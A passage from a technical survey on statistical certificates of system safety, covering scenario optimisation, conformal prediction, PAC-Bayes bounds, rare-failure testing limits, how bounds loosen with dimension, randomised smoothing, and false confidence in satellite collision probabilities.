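The engineer can also solve the problem first and count the support scenarios afterwards, using software from Wooding and colleagues. If only three of the 3,260 scenarios support the solution, the bound falls from 1% to 0.76%, however many variables the design has. If all ten possible support scenarios are present, the bound rises to 1.19%, because the method doesn't fix the count in advance.

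Counting afterwards matters most for neural networks, because they have too many weights for the original theorem to be useful and training them is not a convex problem. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, train a network to act as a certificate function that separates safe from unsafe trajectories. Instead of support scenarios, they count the trajectories in a compression set, a subset from which training would produce the same network. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 10⁻⁵, their average bound on the risk was 5.2% for one safe system. Checking the trajectories directly, without a certificate function, gave 1.8%, and a Clopper–Pearson bound on 1,000 safe trajectories is tighter still, at 1.1%. In a harder example, where about 1.1% of trajectories were unsafe, the certificate's bound was 38.8% and the direct one 4.2%. The learned function may help with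 designing a controller later, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than counting failures.

### One binomial sum

For ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the three methods need the following numbers of cases:

| Failures allowed in a holdout test | Scores above the conformal margin | Scenario design variables | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,375 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,661 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,905 |
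| 9 | 9 | 10 | 3,260 |

The rows agree because all three methods use the same binomial sum. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) made the link between two of them exact. Finding a conformal margin is a scenario problem with one variable, in which one discards the r largest scores and finds the smallest number at least as large as all the rest. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title extends the connection to controller designs that discard samples, and describes this extension as mainly a matter of interpretation.

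However, a holdout test needs 1,375 cases in addition to the data used for the design, while the scenario method uses its 3,260 scenarios both to choose a ten-variable design and to certify it.

### Whether conformal prediction can certify a failure rate

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several published safety analyses of neural controllers and robots misuse the conformal guarantee. If an unsafe run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, the conformal prediction can only be "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second is never wrong. In their example, there are two calibration runs, and the prediction is "safe" unless both fail. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E², the prediction will be wrong at a rate of at most E. But if the true failure rate is above E, the guarantee holds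 only because the prediction is "safe or unsafe" often enough. They conclude that the method does not estimate the failure rate and that analysts should use Clopper–Pearson or a similar interval.

The advice is good, but the example proves less than they suggest. If E = 50% and the true failure rate is 60%, an analyst who reads "safe" as "the failure rate is at most 50%", and makes no claim when the result is not "safe", is wrong in 64% of samples. A stated confidence of 25% allows errors in up to 75% of samples, so the confidence statement is weak but valid, as long as the analyst fixed both the 50% bound and the 25% confidence level beforehand.

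The clearer mistake is to count the failures first and then set the conformal error rate to match, which the theorem does not allow. Coppola and Mazo find this mistake in a 2024 paper by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal. The error is in the proof, and even here the resulting number can be right, because putting the observed count into the conformal formula gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound, which does allow the failures to be counted first.

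Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, repair the conformal proof by dividing δ among all possible counts of excluded scores, which loosens the bound. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the average bound over 50 trials rose from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 tests, and from 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000. Fixing the number of excluded scores in advance avoids this loosening.

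### The reachability experiments

Dietrich and colleagues tested the methods on the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system whose motion can be chaotic. They estimated its reachable set by fitting an ellipse around 1,500 simulated end states, then used new samples to shrink the ellipse while allowing about 5% of states to fall outside. With 72,347 new samples, the conformal and scenario methods produced nearly identical sets. With only 1,047, the conformal method reduced the ellipse's area of about 19.5 by 3.2, while the scenario method reduced it by 0.2.

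The gap on the smaller sample is weak evidence about the methods, because they had different targets. The conformal set had to contain 95% of states, give or take 5 percentage points, so up to 10% could fall outside. The scenario set could leave out at most 5%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The conformal method therefore excluded 51 samples and the scenario method six. The experimenters used a shortcut formula for the scenario method, and the exact binomial sum would have allowed it to exclude 15. A conformal set held to the same requirement could also exclude 15.

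The paper also has a theorem on choosing parameters so that the two methods agree, but its formula does not work. For 1,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, it gives an ε of about 0.002% and −1 as the number of samples to discard. The experimenters report that solving the equations was numerically unstable, and did not use them. The link O'Sullivan and colleagues proved does not depend on this formula.

Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same data must be used for both the design and the guarantee. They see conformal prediction mainly as a way to improve a poor initial set, and say that a one-variable scenario problem does the same with fewer samples. The first two recommendations follow from the mathematics, but the claim about fewer samples does not, because conformal prediction and the scenario problem need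 the same number of samples to meet the same requirement.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for policies

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, certify robot policies with a bound that also uses a prior. The robot draws its policy at random from a probability distribution. Before seeing any training environments, the engineer chooses a prior distribution over policies, P₀. After training in N random environments, the engineer chooses another, P. For costs between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of P satisfies

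expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far P has moved from P₀. Suppose policies drawn from P fail in 5% of 1,000 training environments, and δ is 1%. If KL is 20, the failure rate in new environments is at most 17%. If the prior was a poor guess and KL is 500, the bound is 55%.

A wrong prior can invalidate a Bayesian certificate. In PAC-Bayes the prior is only a reference point, so a bad one weakens the bound but cannot make it false, provided the engineer chose it without looking at the training environments. P does not have to come from Bayes' rule, so Majumdar and colleagues search directly for the P with the lowest bound. They tested the method in simulation on obstacle avoidance and on neural networks for grasping, and also flew a small drone through obstacles that were not in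 its training.

The bound covers the average over policies drawn from P, so a single drawn policy may do worse. For ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, a sharper form of the inequality requires about 1,800 environments without a failure if P equals P₀, and about 3,800 if KL is 20.

### The limit on rare failures

When no test fails, showing a failure rate below ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε tests, since (1 − ε)^(3/ε) is about 5%. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so showing that a system meets it would take about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

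In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Software that just met it would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem and rejected each of them.

One approach was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first few repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Speeding up the tests helps only with slow systems. If a program handles one input a month, testers can run a lifetime of inputs in days, but a flight controller already handles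 ten or more a second.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, shared errors were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no shared failure. Neural networks trained on the same data can learn the same errors from it.

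### Making failures common in simulation

A simulator allows the engineer to choose which cases to run. In importance sampling, the engineer replaces the real distribution of cases, p, with a distribution q under which failures are frequent. Each failure then counts with weight p(z)/q(z), which corrects for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ over failed runs of p(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ).

Suppose a vehicle fails whenever a Gaussian gust exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Estimating this probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 100 billion runs. If the engineer draws gusts from a distribution centred on six standard deviations instead of zero, about 700 runs are enough.

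The gain depends on knowing p accurately far out in its tail. If real gusts have a standard deviation 10% larger than in the simulator, the true failure rate is 25 times the estimate. A badly chosen q causes a different error. If the vehicle also fails in equally strong gusts from the opposite side, the estimate is half the true rate, because the shifted distribution almost never produces those gusts. The results still look just as precise.

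Splitting, another technique for rare events, divides the path to a failure into stages, for example by how close the vehicle comes to an obstacle. The simulator copies the runs that reach each stage and continues them with fresh random disturbances. If one run in ten advances at each of nine stages, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹, and under good conditions 9,000 runs can estimate it to within about 30%. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state. The stages must also lie on the way to failure, so the method can miss a crash that no near miss precedes, such as one that happens because the system suddenly misreads an image.

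Both techniques estimate the simulator's failure rate, usually with approximate error bars instead of an exact bound like Clopper–Pearson. The real system's rate may differ. Butler and Finelli point out that a reliability model's accuracy at moderate failure rates is little reason to trust it at extremely low ones, and the same applies to a simulator's model of gusts or sensor faults. Checking directly that real failures are as rare as simulated ones would again take billions of hours of operation.

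## How the bounds loosen as dimension grows

A guarantee that is useful with one unknown number may be useless with a thousand. Dimension means the number of things that can vary, such as a network's inputs, a vehicle's state variables or a model's unknown parameters. As it grows, a worst-case bound can widen because the true worst case gets worse, or because the simple set used to enclose the possible values, such as a box, includes more values that can't occur. Only the first cause means that the system has become more dangerous. More computation usually reduces the second, but the amount needed may grow exponentially with dimension.

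### Adding up errors

A vehicle that estimates its position by adding up d measured movements also adds up d measurement errors. If each error lies between −1 and 1, the total can be as large as d. If the errors are also independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( |total| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2d)).

Errors of opposite sign mostly cancel, so for a probability of 10⁻⁹, t is only about 6.5√d. This makes t about 65 for 100 errors and 654 for 10,000 errors, even though 10,000 errors could in principle add up to 10,000.

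For fewer than about 43 errors, Hoeffding's bound is looser than the worst case. For ten errors, the bound is 21, although their total cannot exceed 10. A sharper inequality would not help much here. If each error is 1 or −1 with equal probability, 30 errors all have the same sign about twice in a billion trials, so a bound that fails at most once in a billion trials has to be 30.

The √d bound relies on the errors being independent. Suppose each error is 1 or −1, and the day's temperature makes the chance of a 1 either 55% or 45% for the whole journey, with equal probability. Each error still averages zero, and the correlation between any two is only 1%. But the total of 10,000 errors is usually near 1,000 or −1,000, and its absolute value exceeds 654 more than 999 times in 1,000. If all the errors are equal, the total is always 10,000 or −10,000. An analyst who cannot rule out a shared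 cause, like the braking car's sensor offset, therefore cannot rely on the √d bound.

### Boxes that overshoot

A ball fills 52% of the smallest cube around it in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. This difference in volume overstates the harm to a certificate, which usually depends on how far the set extends towards the unsafe region. If the true set is a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin in d dimensions, the sum of a point's coordinates is at most √d, while in the cube it can reach d. In ten dimensions the cube has 400 times the ball's volume, but the resulting bound on the sum is only 3.2 times too large.

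Boxing the possible states again at every step loosens the bounds further, a problem called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system's state rotates by 45° about the origin at each step, and the analyst stores the possible states as an upright box. A square turned by 45° needs a box √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including corners that no real state can reach, and the analyst boxes the result again. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times its original width, while the true set is still a square of the original size.

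*Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* gives the overshoot for a linear map T as

‖T‖ⁿ / ‖Tⁿ‖,

where the norm ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can widen a box. The numerator applies that factor n times, while the denominator measures the true effect of all n steps together. Dimension makes the problem worse because a rotation in d dimensions can widen a box by as much as √d per step. In 16 dimensions the factor can be 4, and 20 steps then overshoot about a trillionfold.

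Deep networks have the same problem. A network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can amplify a change in its input, is at most the product of its layers' constants. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls this product overly pessimistic. If one linear layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, the pair amplifies nothing, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

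One remedy is to build the network from layers whose constants are 1, so that their product stays at 1 however many layers there are. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and scales the design to between one and two billion parameters. A single run of such a network certifies that the prediction cannot change until the input has moved by at least the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2.

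Zonotopes avoid wrapping differently. A linear map transforms each of a zonotope's line segments exactly, so the rotated square remains a square. But if four disturbances each add a segment at every step, 1,000 steps add 4,000 segments. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation (2015)* defines a zonotope's order as its number of segments per dimension, so the order would be about 1,000 in a system with four state variables. To keep the order down, the analyst merges short segments into a box, which brings back some of the wrapping.

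For nonlinear systems, a Taylor model expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the error. The polynomial preserves the relationships between variables, so wrapping affects mainly the interval. An error of one millionth that grows 1,024-fold is still about a thousandth. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates (2025)* encloses Taylor models in zonotopes, which reduces a safety proof to checking that one zonotope lies inside another. But Taylor models require much more computation in high dimensions. A fourth-order polynomial has 210 coefficients in six variables and 316,251 in fifty, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

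### The cost of splitting

Splitting the input region into small boxes reduces overshoot, because bounds are tighter on smaller sets. But cutting the range of each of d inputs into k parts produces kᵈ boxes. With ten parts per input, a computer that checks a million boxes per second takes a tenth of a second for five inputs, about three hours for ten, and about three million years for twenty. This is why verifiers for image networks split on the signs of neurons instead.

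A similar count applies when an analyst can only sample an unknown function. Suppose d inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and the function changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, measured as the largest change in any one input. Each sample then determines the function to within 0.1 over a cube of side 0.1 centered on it, so covering the whole space takes 10ᵈ samples.

No algorithm can avoid this sample requirement under the same assumptions. With fewer than 10ᵈ samples, at least one of the small cubes has no sample in its interior. A spike of height 0.1 could fit inside that cube without breaking the steepness limit or changing any of the readings, so any sound method must allow for it. A network verifier can do better because it uses the weights and can sometimes prove that no spike exists.

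### What probabilistic methods pay

A Bayesian or frequentist region for many parameters must cover all of them together. Suppose an estimate of d parameters has independent Gaussian errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared length of the combined error is the sum of d squared errors, each averaging 1, so the combined error typically has a length of about √d. The radius of a 95% region is 2.0 for one parameter, 4.3 for ten and 32.8 for a thousand. An analyst who cares about only one parameter can still use a radius of 2.0.

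The proven bounds for set-membership estimates can loosen far more as dimension grows. Halving Xu and Li's basic bound for general convex noise sets takes 16 times as much data with four state variables and about 1,000 times as much with ten.

A Gaussian process needs more readings in high dimensions because each reading gives little information about the function elsewhere. Suppose 100 readings are taken at random points in a unit cube, the kernel is squared-exponential with a length-scale of 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.01. With one input, the readings are largely redundant. Their information gain is about 13, and the standard deviation at a typical new point falls from 1 to about 0.02. With 20 inputs, nearly all the readings are several length-scales apart. The information gain is about 230, close to the maximum of 231, but the standard deviation is still 0.99.

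High information gain therefore widens the safety band in two ways. The readings barely reduce σ where the analyst has not measured, and the multiplier β grows with the gain. With a 1% error rate and noise of the assumed size, the noise term in β rises from about 6 with one input to 22 with 20 inputs.

For n readings, d inputs and a squared-exponential kernel, the usual upper bound on the gain grows as (ln n)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel, the bound grows roughly as n^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν sets the smoothness. At the common choice ν = 2.5 with five or more inputs, the standard argument no longer shows that the average band narrows as readings accumulate, because β grows at least as fast as σ shrinks.

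Scenario optimisation is less sensitive to dimension, and the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to the number of design variables once that number is large. Adding dimensions to the tested cases does not increase the number of samples needed if the number of design variables stays the same.

### Why a holdout test ignores dimension

A holdout test with ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶ needs 1,375 clean runs, whether the system has five inputs or 150,528. Each run either passes or fails, so the number of failures in M independent runs follows a binomial distribution that depends only on M and the failure rate p. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

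The test avoids exponential growth in the number of runs because it doesn't examine every region. If the range of each of ten inputs is divided into ten parts, there are ten billion boxes, and 1,375 runs reach at most 1,375 of them. If the system fails in one case in 1,000, there is a 25% chance that every run passes. The certificate would still be correct, because it guarantees only that the failure rate is below 1%.

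The engineer also has to finalize the system before the test. If the same runs are used to choose among many candidates, a simple bound must account for the chance that any of them passes by luck. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so this bound would require about 2.2 billion clean runs. Testing the chosen network on fresh runs brings the requirement back to 1,375.

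### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random tests to obtain a guarantee about every small change to an input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness? (2026)* points out that an exact worst-case search over such changes is intractable for modern networks, whereas smoothing works with any classifier without modification. The procedure for an image is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let the network classify the noisy copy.
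2. Repeat this many times and count the votes. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.
3. Use the votes to compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of that label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the label stays the same for every image within a distance of r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations, so a p of 84% with σ = 0.5 gives r = 0.5. The distance is Euclidean (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

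The formula comes from a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) restates it. Moving the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the label a probability of p, the one whose probability falls fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For that classifier, only the noise along the direction of the move matters, so the formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

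*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. Even if all the votes agree, p is at most 99.993% and r at most 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit on r only to 4.3σ. The guarantee covers every change within r, but it can be wrong if the random votes were unrepresentative. It applies only to the smoothed classifier and does not guarantee that the label is correct.

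### The dimension barrier

A fixed ℓ2 radius allows less change per pixel value as images get larger. If all d values change by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is √d times that amount. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of up to about 0.009 per value in a small colour image with 3,072 values. In a photograph with 150,528 values, it covers only about 0.0013 per value, a third of one brightness step out of 255. It still covers larger changes to part of the photograph, such as a full step in any 16,256 of the values.

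More noise would increase the radius, and according to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability (2023)*, Cohen and colleagues expected larger images to tolerate more of it. But to guarantee against changes of up to 8 brightness steps in every value in the photograph when p is 99%, σ would have to be about 5.2, or about five times the range from black to white.

Three papers in 2020 proved that other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value. The proof uses a classifier that compares the sum of all d values with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum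 by εd, which matches the noise once ε is about σ/√d.

For σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 99% and 1%, Gaussian noise guarantees that the prediction stays the same if each value in the photograph changes by at most 0.0030. The theorem shows that no noise of this kind can raise that limit above 0.0091 for every classifier with those probabilities. Noise that is uniform over a cube is much worse than Gaussian noise, because its limit per value falls as 1/d.

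Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independent noise. They proved that if noise makes every base classifier robust to a fixed change per value, its variance must be proportional to d in at least 99% of the values. Yang and colleagues also let the noise depend on the image. Their theorem covers any scheme that uses only label probabilities under noise and still lets some classifier tell distant images apart. At a fixed level of confidence, such a scheme can guarantee robustness only to changes of order 1/√d or smaller per value, and its ℓ2 radius cannot grow with d.

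These theorems limit what a certificate can prove from label probabilities. They do not show that the smoothed classifier is fragile, because its boundary may be much farther away than that of the worst classifier with the same probabilities. The barrier is therefore a form of overshoot, which extra information about the classifier can reduce.

### Ways round the barrier

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, collect more information by counting votes under a second noise distribution, which they can confine to a ball around the image. If the network makes no mistakes in that ball, the certificate can rule out the nearby flat boundary that limits the ordinary method. Suppose the ball holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, and the first distribution is a suitable generalised Gaussian. For sufficiently large d, the certified radius is then at least

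0.02σ√d.

With σ = 0.5, the guarantee covers a change of 0.01 per value, regardless of image size. If 150,528 values are enough for the theorem to apply, the radius for the photograph is 3.9 instead of 0.5.

Sampling cannot confirm that the ball contains no mistakes. After 100,000 clean samples, an analyst can be 99.9% confident only that the error rate is below about 7 in 100,000. Li and colleagues found that allowing for this uncertainty quickly suppresses the √d growth, though their method still certified larger radii than ordinary smoothing. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, changed the shape of the noise and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by up to 6.4%. They also warn that real classifiers may not satisfy the no-mistakes condition well. The condition therefore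 removes the barrier in theory, but in practice the barrier is only somewhat weaker.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing (2024)* splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. It starts from an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of 5/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. That conclusion is misleading for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, because the bound also contains the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise, and that radius grows as √d. With σ = 0.5 and a label probability of 99%, the bound is about 2.6 for 3,072 values and 2.5 for 150,528. Splitting the image replaces 1/√d with 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. For equal halves, this raises the upper bound by a factor of 2.8 but does not change how it scales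 with d.

The similarly named *Dual Randomized Smoothing (2025)* adapts the noise level to each image, and proves that this is valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. It performs well at both small and large radii, which a single noise level cannot do. But Yang and colleagues' theorem covers noise that depends on the image, so the barrier remains.

These theorems don't cover methods that use the network's weights. On about a third of CIFAR-10 test images, α,β-CROWN can certify a specially trained network for changes of 8/255, or 0.031, per value. That is more than three times the 0.009 guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at the same image size. LipNeXt also uses the weights and doesn't need the 100,000 votes, but its certificates are for ℓ2 distance, and at the size of the photograph even an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees less than one brightness step per value.

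In the table, d is the number of errors, inputs, parameters or pixel values, and the rates leave out constant factors. Several of the rates are upper bounds, so a particular system may do better.

| Method | Quantity that grows | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sum of errors | Bound on the total | d |
| Hoeffding's bound for independent errors | Bound on the total | √d |
| Box around a ball | Overshoot when bounding a sum | √d |
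| New box after each of n rotations | Overshoot in width | Up to d^(n/2) |
| Taylor model of order m | Coefficients per state variable | dᵐ |
| Splitting each input into k parts | Boxes to check | kᵈ |
| Sampling a function of limited steepness | Samples for a fixed accuracy | Exponential in d |
| Gaussian confidence region | Radius | √d |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | Information gain from n readings | Up to (ln n)^(d+1) |
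| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | Information gain from n readings | About n^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| Scenario optimisation | Samples, for d design variables | d |
| Holdout test of a fixed system | Number of tests | Does not grow |
| Gaussian smoothing | Noise σ for a fixed change per pixel value | √d |

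## How probabilistic calibration fails

A miscalibrated probability can lead an analyst to certify an unsafe system. This is more dangerous than the error caused by a bound that loosens with dimension, which can lead the analyst to reject a safe system. A stated risk of 1% can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, and in some cases more data makes the error worse.

### Satellites on a collision course

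When two satellites are about to pass close together, their operators must decide whether to move one. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the standard calculation of collision probability. The calculation reduces the encounter to a plane, where the satellites collide if the distance between them is at most R, their combined radius. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation S in each direction. The analyst centres a Gaussian distribution on the estimate, and the collision probability is the share of that distribution within R of zero.

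This probability is highest when the estimate is exactly zero, which means a direct hit. Even then it is only

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

If S is ten times R, the computed probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, so the analyst always computes at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites will miss, even if they are on a collision course. Ratios above ten are normal, since satellites are metres across and their positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres.

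Worse tracking can make an encounter look safer. For an estimated miss distance of 5R, the collision probability peaks at about 1.5% when S is 3.5R, then falls to 0.12% at 20R and 0.002% at 160R. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. Poor tracking doesn't change the satellites' paths, so the fall doesn't reflect a safer encounter, as it would if a faulty thruster were physically scattering one satellite over a wider area.

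Operators can respond to much smaller probabilities, but they become less likely to be warned of a collision as S grows relative to R. A NASA team treated any encounter with a collision probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. If a direct hit is coming, the chance that the computed probability exceeds a threshold T is about 1 − 2TS²/R². For NASA's threshold, that chance is 91% when S is ten times R and 65% when S is twenty times R. When S is more than about 34 times R, the computed probability never exceeds the threshold. With a combined radius of 5 m, the operators would get no warning until S fell below about 170 m.

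### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a property of probability itself. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, so when poor data give little support to one, the other gets the rest. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown θ. For any true value of θ, any α and any p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and yet satisfies

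P_D( P(A | D) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p.

For example, with α = 1% and p = 99%, some false statement gets at least 99% probability in at least 99% of data sets.

The proof uses a number η large enough that the peak of the density, which varies with the data, stays below η with probability at least p. Let B be a neighbourhood of the true value with volume α/η. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability of B is at most η × α/η = α. The set A of all values outside B then has probability at least 1 − α, even though it excludes the true value.

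The theorem alone is little cause for alarm, because B may be tiny. A posterior for a car's deceleration will give a high probability to "the deceleration is not within a millionth of 7.15", even if 7.15 is exactly right, but nobody would base a decision on that statement. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter in the satellite problem, because the satellites' size fixes the collision region, which is small compared with the uncertainty. However, the direct calculation shows this, and the theorem adds little to it.

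### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that 99.5% is the correct figure for a different question. Morris, Hejduk and Newman show in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the standard calculation relies on a flat prior, which treats every relative position in the plane as equally likely. If real encounters were spread out that evenly, only 0.5% of those with S = 10R and an estimate of zero would end in a collision. The 99.5% figure would then be well calibrated across encounters but useless for detecting collisions, because every collision could get a "safe" verdict even if very few "safe" verdicts were wrong.

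The flat prior may not match real encounters. Morris and colleagues combined the collision probabilities for each of two satellites over several years and compared the totals with a model of debris traffic. The two methods agreed for one satellite, but for the other the combined probability was much higher than the traffic model's. They expected any error from the flat prior to make the combined probability too low, so at least one of the two methods must be wrong.

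They also calculated what share of direct hits a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would catch one day ahead, using the tracking uncertainties of three real missions. The averages were 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. A test that assumes a collision unless the estimate would be very unlikely under that assumption could catch 99.99%, but it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

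Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend the existing practice in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*. They agree that a low probability from poor data does not prove safety. However, manoeuvres have risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster, so they think operators should move a satellite only when there is positive evidence of danger. This rule is reasonable for a warning system, but a safety certificate requires evidence that the system is safe, so an analyst who certifies a system because the data are too poor to show danger has misused the probability.

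### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, propose a frequentist alternative. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but it is constructed so that its intervals have the right coverage for every true value. They build one directly for the distance between the satellites instead of starting with the two coordinates. If R is 2, S is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5, the Bayesian calculation gives 95% confidence in a miss, while the confidence distribution gives 78%.

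In simulations where the true distance between the satellites was 1.99, just close enough for a collision, the Bayesian method assigned a higher probability to a miss as the noise increased. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of data sets, as it should.

Cunen and colleagues conclude that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply with a counterexample in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*. If the true distance is 2, the statement "the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5" is false, yet the confidence distribution tends to give it high confidence. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the false confidence theorem doesn't apply, because the distribution assigns positive probability to a distance of exactly zero and so has no bounded density.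 This is correct, but the counterexample doesn't depend on the theorem because it comes from a simulation.

The dispute hardly matters for satellites, because operators only need to know whether the distance is below R, and both sides agree that a confidence distribution is reliable for such one-sided questions. An analyst with a different question must construct a new distribution for it.

Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, proposes dropping the requirement that degrees of belief add up to 1, so that poor data can leave both "collision" and "no collision" with little support. Balch and colleagues recommend a simple version of this idea. The operator draws an ellipse around the estimated relative position, using a method whose ellipses contain the true position in, say, 99% of data sets, and moves the satellite if the ellipse overlaps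 the collision region. This rule misses at most 1% of collisions. When S is ten times R, it requires a manoeuvre for any estimated miss distance up to about 31R.

### Where learned systems are exposed

The satellite calculation applies unchanged to a vehicle that uses a neural network to locate a post. If the vehicle and the post have a combined radius of 1 m and the network's error is 10 m in each direction, the computed probability of hitting the post cannot exceed 0.5%.

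The direction of the error depends on the shape of the unsafe region. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, considers a Gaussian estimate with a flat prior and a true value on the boundary of a convex set. Unless the boundary is a single flat surface, the posterior probability of being outside the set is systematically too high. This bias makes the system look too safe when the convex set is an obstacle, and too dangerous when it is the safe region, such as a lane with two edges. A single threshold, like the minimum deceleration in the braking example, causes no bias.

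Calibration can be much worse for ratios. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) gives an example in which two unknown means are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. With 100 readings of each and a noise level of 1, the standard error is ten times the smaller mean, and the data barely constrain the ratio. Yet in more than 80% of data sets, the posterior gives a probability of at most 5% to the range from 6 to 14. Time to collision is also a ratio, distance divided by closing speed, and it is hard to estimate when the closing speed is small.

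An analyst can test for false confidence before using a posterior by repeatedly simulating data from a barely unsafe system, running the whole calculation on each dataset, and counting how often it certifies the system. The analyst can keep using Bayesian methods, although Balch and colleagues' broader conclusions might suggest abandoning them. But the analyst has to choose which unsafe systems to simulate, and with many parameters there may be too many kinds to cover.

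### A posterior that settles on the wrong value

In the satellite problem, the model was right but the data were poor. When the model is wrong, good data make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. As data accumulate, a posterior usually concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model cannot represent the truth, those parameters are still wrong, and they are closest only under the conditions in which the data were collected.

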